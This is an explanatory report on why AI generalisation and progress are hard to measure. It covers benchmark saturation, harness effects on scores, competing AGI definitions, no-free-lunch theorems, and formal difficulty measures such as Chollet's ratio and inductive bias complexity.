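# Which Generalisations Are Easy for AI, and How Fast Is It Advancing? The Problem of Measurement

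## The question and the terms it needs

In machine learning, generalisation means success on cases that were not in the training data. Every useful AI system generalises to some degree. A spam filter catches messages that nobody has sent before, and a chatbot answers questions that nobody has put in exactly those words. But systems also fail on new cases, and the failures do not match human ideas of what is hard. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) described leading systems that answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science yet struggled to count the objects in a picture. Researchers have no accepted measure that predicts which new cases a given system will handle, so it is hard to judge how general today's systems are or how fast they are improving.

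Thane Ruthenis (2023) ran into this problem in a LessWrong comment on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. He was defending the view that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and another commenter asked what observation would convince him that a system which looked general was not. His test was to invent or find a board game about as complex as chess that the model has never seen, then explain the rules to it in text, with pictures if it can read them. He predicted that a model without general intelligence would not play as well as an average person learning the game from the same explanation.

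He had borrowed the test almost word for word from *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, an August 2022 forum thread in which users tried to guess the limits of OpenAI's next model. The user who first proposed it was about 90% confident that GPT-4 would fail.

The test is meaningful because the game is explained only in words. DeepMind's program AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi at a superhuman level, but it learned them by playing against itself, under rules its makers fixed before training. According to a Scientific American article on a similar proposal, AlphaZero is helpless in a game it has not trained on. A person can play a passable game after hearing the rules.

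Ruthenis then withdrew most of his test. He wrote that he would trust the result only once someone had settled how complex the game must be, and how different from all known board games, so that the model could not simply carry over what it already knew. He doubted that anyone could settle this, because "it's unclear in which directions it's easy to generalize". A direction here is a way in which new cases differ from the training cases. They may be longer or harder, belong to another subject, or have answers that are harder to check. He did name one feat that would satisfy him, which was for a model to invent a whole new scientific field, without human steering, on the way to solving some other problem, but he called that an overly high bar.

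### Three questions inside one test

Suppose that a model passes. The result bears on three separate questions, and people often answer one of them when they mean another.

One is how far the new game lay from the training data. A game that looks new may be a mixture of chess and draughts, in which case the model could succeed by interpolation, combining concepts it already has without forming a new one. This distance is hard to judge even when only one rule changes. In the GPT-4 thread, one user imagined chess in which a pawn may advance up to six squares on its first move, and gave 90% odds that no AI would beat a human at it within two years without first practising that variant. Another thought that a program in the style of AlphaZero might retrain on the changed rules in about twenty minutes, and then match a person who had spent the same time thinking. How far the variant is from chess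 depends on the learner, and both users had only intuition to go on.

Success at a new game may also not show generality, since a model may learn new games readily and still be poor at planning a budget or running an experiment. Failure would not necessarily show a lack of generality either. Ruthenis set the bar at the average human beginner, and roughly half of human beginners fall below the average, so if people count as generally intelligent, many generally intelligent players would fail his test.

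The remaining question is how fast AI is advancing. If a 2023 model fails at the game and a 2026 model passes, something has improved, but the two results do not show how much or how widely. The developer may have built a system that learns better in every domain, or may have trained the later model on thousands of invented board games, which would improve its play but leave most of its other abilities unchanged. The user who proposed the original test anticipated this and excluded from his prediction any model that had practised on synthetic games of that kind, but outsiders usually cannot check whether a model has done so. Until someone can say how different a new task is from what a system has already practised, judging how general the system is and how fast AI is advancing will both involve some guesswork.

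A government or company that mistakes a general system for a narrow one may release it with safeguards that fit only the tasks in its safety tests. Mistaking a narrow system for a general one may lead to costly restrictions that protect nobody. Policymakers already face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting can leave society exposed. Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards.

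### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights. It is trained in two main phases, which shape its abilities in different ways.

The first phase, pre-training, consists of text prediction. Software cuts an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. The training program compares this forecast with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

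penalty = −log p(next token | all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection.

The procedure includes no specific instructions about chess, law or arithmetic, but a model predicts the next move in a printed chess game better if it keeps track of the board. Knowledge of the subject helps in the same way with everything else that people write about. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that text prediction is a special kind of task because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

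In the second phase, developers use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The model writes many attempts at a problem. A scoring program or a human judge rates each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. Much of this work relies on verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as a sum with a known result, a program that must pass a set of tests, or a proof in a language that a proof checker can read. Because checking is quick, a model can practise on these tasks at great scale. An essay or a business plan has no automatic checker, and ratings from human judges are slower and noisier.

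*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, attributes the model's abilities to pre-training, reinforcement learning and work on alignment (making a model act as people intend). Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from training done after pre-training, and from letting models use more computation on intermediate steps before they answer. Earlier gains had come mostly from larger models and more data.

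A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can learn about an unfamiliar game only from the text in front of it: the rules, the moves so far and its own notes. The board-game test therefore measures what a model can do with new instructions without changing its weights. A human beginner's brain, by contrast, keeps changing during play.

The training distribution is the range and frequency of the examples on which a system was trained. A new case can still lie well inside it. A model trained on millions of additions may never have seen a particular pair of six-digit numbers, but adding them is the same kind of task. Cases outside the distribution differ in kind, and systems vary greatly in how much difference they can handle. Language models tolerate far larger changes than the agents described in NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, which predates the game results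 of September 2026. Those agents mastered a video game through reinforcement learning, then failed when someone shifted the colours or positions on the screen.

A large language model's training text covers much of what people have published. Developers add practice tasks of their own and have commercial reasons to keep the details of the training data private. So when a user gives a model a supposedly new problem, neither the user nor most researchers can say with confidence how new it is.

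### Benchmarks, saturation and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. It lets researchers compare systems on equal terms, and nearly all public claims about AI progress rest on benchmarks in some way. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, made the standard objection to them in 2019. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument that a benchmark score measures skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without giving the system any general ability to reason.

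A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer rank them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A better model could score little or no higher on either. Researchers respond with harder benchmarks, so charts of progress continue in different units. Other tests were not yet saturated when Astra appeared. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, for example. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese essay on when AGI can be said to have arrived, describes that test as closer to real office work.

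The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

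Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is Astra's score under the same set-up as other models, and the second is its score with the memory features that its maker designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an enormous jump, but the mixed comparison overstates how fast systems are improving.

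Small changes in set-up mattered well before this. In the GPT-4 thread, one user predicted that the model couldn't multiply five-digit numbers. GPT-4 got 12,345 × 13,579 wrong when asked to work it out step by step. Another user then led it through the digits, the shifted rows and the additions in three separate prompts, and it got the correct answer, 167,632,755. Whether GPT-4 "could" multiply such numbers depended on how much of the procedure the user supplied.

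### AGI, pre-AGI systems and weak AGI

Artificial general intelligence is roughly an AI that can do or learn whatever people can. This report uses that as a working definition, but researchers and companies dispute nearly every part of it.

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which 吴 cites, defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the range of cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten areas, taken from the theory behind human intelligence tests, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term storage of new memories. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

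These definitions can classify the same system differently. A system that outperformed people at most paid work but kept no lasting memories could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but could not score above 90% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats such conflicts as a flaw in the concept itself that more evidence about what systems can do will not fix.

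Human ability is also an imprecise standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in ability, schooling and access to tools. Ruthenis's average beginner has the same weakness, because a strong chess player and someone who has never played a board game are both beginners at a new game. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that a definition based on human abilities should not use the word "general" at all.

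The dispute has practical consequences. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought AGI had been reached, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. ARC Prize, whose own benchmark Astra had just saturated, declined to call the model AGI. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that AGI was already here.

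Part of the confusion comes from conflating generality with the level of intelligence. Musser separates them: a pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, while the first large language models were general, in Agüera y Arcas's view, though barely articulate. This distinction helps define two more terms. A pre-AGI system lacks general intelligence, however capable it is. It might write better software than most professionals and prove difficult theorems, but still fail on a problem that requires a concept its training did not supply. A weak AGI has general intelligence but performs at or below the human level. It might play the new board game badly, as many people would, yet be able to learn it and then learn quite different things.

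Both terms imply that a system either has generality or lacks it, regardless of how well it performs. Ruthenis holds this view and compares generality to a threshold. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework instead grades systems by depth of performance and breadth of ability, with "Emerging AGI" as the first level. On that view, the line between an advanced pre-AGI system and a weak AGI is partly a matter of choice.

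## What the space of problems is and why averages over it mislead

Whether a system counts as general depends on which tasks an evaluator considers. In principle, a map of all tasks would settle the question. It would need a list of tasks, a weight for each task for adding up scores, a measure of how far new tasks are from those already practised, and an order of difficulty. Each of these requires a choice that cannot be made on mathematical grounds alone.

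The list is the easiest part. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes a task as an exchange of signals between an agent and an environment. In each round the environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. Formally, an environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation o and reward r in round k, given everything that has happened so far, including the agent's actions a:

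μ(oₖrₖ | o₁r₁a₁ … oₖ₋₁rₖ₋₁aₖ₋₁)

The environment's reward measures how well the agent does, so specifying the environment also specifies the goal. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Almost any game, puzzle or job can be described in this form.

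Legg and Hutter had to restrict the set of all such rules, because it is too large to list and includes rules that no computer could run. They kept only environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, which still leaves infinitely many.

### Weighting tasks by simplicity

Equal weights are impossible on an infinite list, because the weights have to add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then 58.

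Their yardstick for simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have no such shortcut. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and the sum runs over all the environments on the list. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess carries little weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that merely records which actions have paid off after which observations would beat it.

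The score K can only be approximated. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run for ever, and there is no general way to tell which.

The score also depends on the reference machine, the abstract computer for which the programs are written. This matters little for K, since changing the machine adds at most the length of a translation program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect on the intelligence score can be much larger. For example, an environment could give full reward for ever to an agent that first presses "left", and none to an agent that first presses "right". If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that starts with "left" scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with "right" scores below 0.001, whatever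 else they can do. Leike and Hutter used a related construction to prove that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, comes as close as one likes to the top score on some reference machine.

Such machines are contrived, but no one has found a principled way to exclude them. A rule allowing only machines that an ordinary computer can imitate with a short program would still depend on which computer we call ordinary.

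Even with a sensible choice of machine, the weights would be awkward. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. Most work that people would pay for surely takes longer to describe, so it would hardly affect the score.

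### No free lunch

On a finite list, equal weights are possible, but they make learning useless. In 1996 David Wolpert proved the first "no free lunch" theorems, which show that if all possible problems are equally likely, every learning algorithm does equally well on average on cases outside its training data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a proof by counting. Suppose a hidden rule labels each of ten inputs yes or no, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. A learner that sees the correct labels for seven inputs can eliminate all but eight rules. Those eight contain every combination of labels for the other three inputs. Four of them label any given unseen input yes and four label it no, so with equal weights the learner can do no better than guess at random.

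*The Relativity of AGI* correctly concludes that "general learning" means nothing until someone fixes a distribution of tasks. But a single system could still be good at most of the things people care about, because real tasks are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible tasks.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain why averages over all possible problems mislead. A dataset drawn uniformly from all possible datasets is nearly always noise, because at most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real datasets, by contrast, compress well. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as pictures and fed them to neural networks designed for images. The networks generalised even though the tables had no spatial structure. A learner with a general preference for simple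 patterns can therefore succeed in many unrelated subjects.

*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, describes exactly when all search algorithms, which look for the best of many options, perform equally well on average. The problems must be equally likely, and shuffling the values that any problem in the set gives its options must produce another problem in the set. Practical sets of problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, randomly shuffling the scores of the timetables in a timetabling problem does not produce another timetabling problem.

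Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, uses the uniform distribution over problems as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the world. He argues that an algorithm does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it meets, and that knowing those problems are not uniformly distributed isn't enough to show which algorithm to use. He illustrates this with cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data and choosing the method that predicts it best. Over all possible problems, a scientist who chose the method that predicts it worst would win just as often. We reject that approach because of our experience of the world, which no one has managed to write down as a distribution of problems.

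Some philosophers object to starting from a uniform distribution over problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes Schurz's objection that this distribution is itself a strong bias, since it amounts to certainty that the world is irregular. The paper adds that one can ask for a reason to assume any distribution at all. An AI system's average score over "all tasks" is therefore either uninformative or dependent on weights that somebody picked.

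### Distance and difficulty depend on the learner

Kolmogorov complexity also suggests a measure of distance. Goldblum and colleagues use its conditional form, K(y|x), the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. By this measure, chess with one changed rule is always close to chess. But the real distance depends on the learner, as it did with the six-square pawn move. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player under changed rules, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. A useful measure of distance has to take the learner into account, as Chollet's definition of intelligence, covered in the next section, tries to do.

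Difficulty raises a similar problem. Legg and Hutter show that it differs from complexity by imagining an extremely intricate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does. They suggest that a problem is hard when its simplest good solution is complex. But the complexity of a solution depends on what the solver already has built in.

The best-known evidence for this is Moravec's paradox. In 1988 Hans Moravec, a computer scientist, observed that engineers could fairly easily make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. One explanation is that seeing and walking evolved over millions of years, while the ability to do algebra has had very little time to evolve, so the skills that feel effortless to people are intricate.

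The mismatch persists. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, notes that language models can solve mathematics olympiad problems at gold-medal level but cannot write down the answer with a pencil. Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) describes humanoid robots that turn somersaults but struggle to fetch a glass of water. A reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) asked researchers at Boston Dynamics and Agility whether their leading robots could handle any stairs or doorway. One replied, "Not reliably," and the other did not think the problem was totally solved.

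*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* describes the paradox as the field's only principle for telling easy tasks from hard ones. The principle is weak because it contrasts two groups of tasks and gives no scale for those in between. It may also owe some of its fame to selection, since people rarely remark on tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. But it does show that a ranking of tasks by human difficulty can be badly wrong for machines.

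### What an average conceals

Benchmarks avoid the infinite list by testing a finite sample and reporting the average, but the choice of sample then determines how much each kind of problem counts. In an example from *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022), an agent has to find its way to a reward and succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. The testers then add 1,000 trials in which the reward is directly in front of it. If the agent passes all of these, its score rises from 50% to about 95% (1,050 out of 1,100), although it is no better at navigation.

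Two systems with the same average can also fail in very different ways. Burnell and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars that each complete 62.5% of journeys safely. One is nearly perfect in clear weather but fails on winding roads in fog. The other can handle any weather but occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. An operator could use the first car safely by keeping it off the road in fog, but would have no similar way to avoid the second car's crashes.

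They found the same pattern in real results from the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which AI agents attempt tasks modelled on animal experiments. They compared 68 agents on 99 simple tasks that involved reaching a reward in an open arena. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar success rates. Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close. Size and distance were poor predictors of Sparklemotion's success, but it did noticeably better when the reward was on its left than on its right.

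### The success curve and the item-response model

A success curve plots the probability of success against task difficulty, so it keeps information that is lost in an average. It usually slopes down as difficulty increases. Adding easy trials puts more data at the easy end of the curve without moving the rest of it.

Psychologists who design tests often assume that the curve has a logistic shape, a smooth S. In a common version of the item-response model, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

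P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and a sets how steeply the curve falls. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a = 1, it is 88% for a question two units below the test-taker's ability and 12% for one two units above. A statistician estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who passed what.

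In the navigation example, the model would give the 1,000 added trials a very low difficulty. It would already predict that the agent passes them, so the passes would barely change the estimate of θ. The Epoch Capabilities Index, covered in a later section, uses a model of this kind to combine benchmarks.

However, the estimates depend on who takes the test. Adding many copies of a specialist with unusual strengths to the results would make the questions that suit it look easy. This could easily happen in AI, where one developer may release a dozen closely related models. The statistical model also gives each question the same difficulty for every test-taker, and Moravec's paradox suggests that this assumption fails when people and machines sit the same test.

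### How sharply success falls

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, use the success curve to distinguish the level of difficulty a system can reach from how reliably it solves tasks up to that level. They consider an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, even if it fails every harder task.

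They illustrate this with two agents that both average 0.625 over six groups of questions. One agent scores fairly evenly across the groups, while the other fails two groups completely, so the even scorer looks more general. Sorting the questions by difficulty reverses that impression. The even scorer is erratic at every level and gets every question in one subject wrong, while the other agent is reliable on easy questions and fails only as the questions get harder.

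To put a number on this, let ψ(h) be the agent's success rate on tasks of difficulty h. Then:

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality Γ = 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve. When an agent passes every task up to some difficulty and fails every task above it, the curve is a perfect step, spread is zero and generality is infinite. For example, if tasks are spaced evenly from difficulty 0 to 10, an agent that passes everything up to 5 and nothing above has a capability of 5 and a spread of 0. An agent that passes half the tasks at every level has the same capability, but a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2.

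The distinction between capability and generality matters for telling an advanced pre-AGI system, which might have high capability but low generality, from a weak AGI, which might have the reverse. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a small-scale case of this in a test where 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability, but most of the people were more general. The programs solved difficult series of the type they were built for and missed simple series of other types.

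The result depends on how the evaluator measures difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, a form of decision tree was the most general under one measure of difficulty, and a support vector machine, which works quite differently, was the most general under another. An evaluator could even rank as "hard" exactly those tasks that a system fails, which would give any system a perfect step curve and infinite generality. Ranking tasks by how hard humans find them prevents this, but it makes the judgement of which failures are strange depend on a human view of difficulty.

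### Whether generality is enough

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (*On the Measure of a Model*, 2025) argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. They see three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: that a system should do well across many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent what matters, and that a real underlying trait explains success. They hold that only the first is necessary. Part of their evidence is that models that do better on the ARC puzzles do not always do better on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. This is a good reason to distrust any single test, though popularity with users doesn't measure general ability either.

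Their definition of generality changes partway through. At first it is the average score over a distribution of tasks, which would mean that the agent in the navigation example became almost twice as general when the testers added trivial trials. Later they reject any measure that depends only on the average, for much the same reason as Burnell and colleagues, and define generality as one divided by the spread of the success curve. They present this as following Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but they calculate spread differently, as

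S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system passes. The table applies both formulas to four agents, again with difficulties from 0 to 10. A lower spread means higher generality.

| What the agent passes | Average score | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 50% | 0 | 3.2 |
| Half the tasks at every level | 50% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
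| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 50% | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Everything | 100% | 0 | 9.1 |

Under the 2025 formula, an agent that fails every easy task gets the same generality score as one that passes them all, and the agent that passes everything gets the lowest score of the four. Dhar and colleagues almost certainly did not intend this. Going back to the 2021 formula would fix it.

The larger claim would still be doubtful, because generality depends on a difficulty scale and a distribution of tasks, and both are choices. Dhar and colleagues ask only for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", but a sample has to be representative of something, and choosing that something raises the problem of weights again. They also offer a proof that testing on more tasks gives stronger guarantees about unseen ones. It assumes that the unseen tasks come from the same distribution as the tested ones,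 which is what an evaluator doubts when a task is new. The proof also contains a mistake. The margin of error in its final formula shrinks to zero given enough examples of a single task, even though unlimited testing at chess would not show how a system does at everything else.

Their claim that an evaluator can plot a success curve without any theory of what intelligence is is better supported. But some underlying traits are still useful. The ability θ in the item-response model is a hidden quantity of the kind they want to do without, yet where the model fits, θ predicts how a system will do on questions it has never attempted, provided someone has already estimated how hard those questions are.

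## Formal measures of how hard a generalisation is

The item-response model estimates difficulty from the answers of earlier test-takers, so it cannot rate a task that nobody has tried. Some researchers have tried to calculate difficulty in advance, from the training data and the new cases. Such a calculation would settle Ruthenis's doubts about his board-game test, because it would measure how much a player must add to what it has already practised.

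### Chollet's ratio

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected to benchmark scores and proposed a definition of intelligence that corrects for training data and built-in knowledge. The definition includes a formula for generalisation difficulty.

Chollet distinguishes a learning system from the "skill program" it produces, which is a fixed procedure for doing one task. During training, the learning system is given a series of situations from that task and receives feedback. The evaluator then runs the skill program on new situations. In chess, the learning system would be the training software and the skill program would be the finished chess player.

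The formula compares two skill programs. The training program is the shortest one that does as well as possible on the training cases, and the solution is the shortest one that does well enough on the new cases. Chollet measures the gap between them with Kolmogorov complexity, K, where K(y|x) is again the length in bits of the shortest program that turns x into y:

generalisation difficulty = K(solution | training program) / K(solution)

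Suppose that the solution takes 100 bits, and that someone who already has the training program needs another 20 bits of instructions to turn it into the solution. The difficulty is 20/100, or 0.2. If the training program already works on the new cases, the difficulty is 0, and if it is no help at all, the difficulty is 1. (Chollet's text describes the ratio as the share of the solution "explained by" the training program, but his formula gives the share left unexplained.)

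In Chollet's illustration, a learner has to label points on a line as true or false. It has seen that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the shortest rules that fit is "true if the number is above zero", but this rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because it keeps the exact positions that the shorter rule discards. Chollet concludes that being prepared for an uncertain future requires extra bits.

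The formula also makes some hard generalisations look trivial. Suppose a neural network learns to add numbers of up to five digits. The shortest program that fits its training cases is almost certainly ordinary addition, since a limit on length would take extra instructions. Ordinary addition also works on 50-digit numbers, so the formula gives a difficulty of zero. Yet networks trained on short sums often fail on longer ones, because training does not reliably find the shortest program. Chollet's ratio measures the gap between two ideal programs, which can differ greatly from the difficulty an actual learner faces.

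### New to the system or new to its developers

A system may handle a new case only because its developers saw it coming. For example, an engineer might study a thousand emails and write a spam filter by hand. The filter has never been trained on anything, so every email is new to it, but its success depends on what the engineer learned from those thousand. Chollet calls success on cases that are new to the system "system-centric" generalisation. His stricter standard, "developer-aware" generalisation, counts only cases that are new to both the system and its developers. The matching formula gives credit for whatever the system contained before training began:

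developer-aware difficulty = K(solution | training program, initial system) / K(solution)

If the developers had built in 15 of the 20 missing bits, the difficulty would fall from 0.2 to 0.05.

The user who first proposed the board-game test made a similar distinction when he excluded models that had practised on synthetic games. Chollet objects for the same reason to benchmarks that pool many tasks developers know in advance. He argues that test tasks should be unknown to both the system and its developers, a principle behind his ARC puzzles.

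He also describes three degrees of generalisation in words. Local generalisation covers new examples of a known task. Broad generalisation covers a whole field, such as driving or housework, including situations the developers did not foresee. Extreme generalisation covers new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. In 2019 he thought only living things had shown extreme generalisation.

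His definition of intelligence combines difficulty with two other quantities, which are also shares of the solution's length. Priors, P, are the share that the initial system already contains. Experience, E, is the share that the training data offers, counting at each step only what the system does not yet know. Leaving aside an average over the possible courses of training, each task contributes

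value × skill × developer-aware difficulty / (P + E)

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen set of tasks.

Suppose value and skill are both 1 in the 100-bit example. A learner that starts with nothing relevant and gets all 100 bits from its training data scores 0.2 / (0 + 1) = 0.2. A learner whose developers built in the 15 bits, and which gets the other 85 from the data, scores 0.05 / (0.15 + 0.85) = 0.05. A slow learner that starts with nothing and has to see everything twice scores 0.2 / (0 + 2) = 0.1. All three end up equally skilled, but their scores differ because they started with different knowledge or needed different amounts of data.

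The "value" in the formula is a weight that the evaluator picks, so the definition does not solve the problem of weighting tasks. Chollet accepts this, and to measure human-like intelligence he would give no weight to tasks irrelevant to human life.

### Counting the rules that fit

*Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a set of possible rules, called the hypothesis space, instead of from program lengths. The training data eliminates every rule that does not fit it. A fraction of the remaining rules also do well on new cases. The learner has to find one of these without further data, so it must rely on its inductive bias, which is everything besides the data that makes it prefer some rules to others, such as a neural network's architecture.

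A hint that halves the number of options is worth one bit, so a hint that narrows them to a fraction f is worth −log₂ f bits. This gives the definition:

inductive bias complexity = −log₂ P(error on new cases ≤ ε, given that the rule fits the training data)

where ε is the highest error that the evaluator will accept.

In a small example, a hidden rule labels each string of three binary digits yes or no, and the learner sees the labels of five of the eight strings. The table gives the labels under two possible rules.

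| String | Number of ones | Does the learner see it? | Hidden rule: "at least two ones" | Hidden rule: "first digit is 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | Seen | no | no |
| 001 | 1 | Seen | no | no |
| 010 | 1 | Seen | no | no |
| 011 | 2 | Seen | yes | no |
| 111 | 3 | Seen | yes | yes |
| 100 | 1 | Unseen | no | yes |
| 101 | 2 | Unseen | yes | yes |
| 110 | 2 | Unseen | yes | yes |

There are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The five seen labels leave 2³ = 8, one for each way of labelling the three unseen strings. Only one of the eight labels all three correctly, so the learner needs −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. If the evaluator accepts one mistake, four of the eight rules qualify and the learner needs only 1 bit.

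Suppose the learner now considers only rules that depend on the number of ones. There are four possible counts, from zero to three, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such rules. The seen strings cover every count, so only one rule fits them and the learner needs 0 bits. If the hidden rule is "at least two ones", the learner labels all three unseen strings correctly.

The same bias fails if the hidden rule is "first digit is 1". The learner then sees a yes only for 111, infers that a string needs three ones, and gets all three unseen strings wrong. The bias excludes the right rule, so the probability in the definition is zero and the number of bits is infinite. Boopathy and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the hypothesis space contains the true rule.

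### Why the numbers explode

Each extra binary digit doubles the number of strings. With 20 digits and still only five seen labels, 1,048,571 strings have no label, and a learner with no bias needs one bit for each. A learner that only counts ones has 21 labels to learn, one for each count from 0 to 20. A restriction that takes half a sentence to state can therefore supply about a million bits. These bits measure how many rules a bias excludes, while Chollet's measure the length of a program, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

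Images vary continuously, but the argument is much the same. If we divide each dimension along which the images vary into ten steps, one dimension gives 10 cells, two give 100, and m give 10ᵐ. A rule has to specify an output for every cell, so the number of choices the learner must make grows exponentially with m. Boopathy and colleagues estimate that the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, vary along about 14 independent dimensions. Their estimate is 27 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and 48 for the larger ones in ImageNet.

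They do not count actual cells. Their hypothesis space contains all functions that vary no faster than a set limit, built up from simple wave patterns. After several approximations they reach

inductive bias complexity ≈ (2d²E − nd) × (a sum of logarithms)

where d is the number of classes, n is the number of training examples, and E is the number of wave patterns, which grows exponentially with m. Each training example removes only d choices. For ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, nd is roughly 10⁹, which is negligible beside a total of about 10⁴¹ bits. Boopathy and colleagues calculate that without a strong inductive bias, a learner would need about 10¹⁵³ images to generalise on ImageNet.

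Omniglot ranks surprisingly high on this measure, at about 10¹⁴⁵ bits, far above ImageNet. In this test, the learner sees one example each of 20 unfamiliar letters and must recognise further examples. The letters are simple, but the learner has to generalise over whole sets of 20 images, so the dimensions of all 20 add up.

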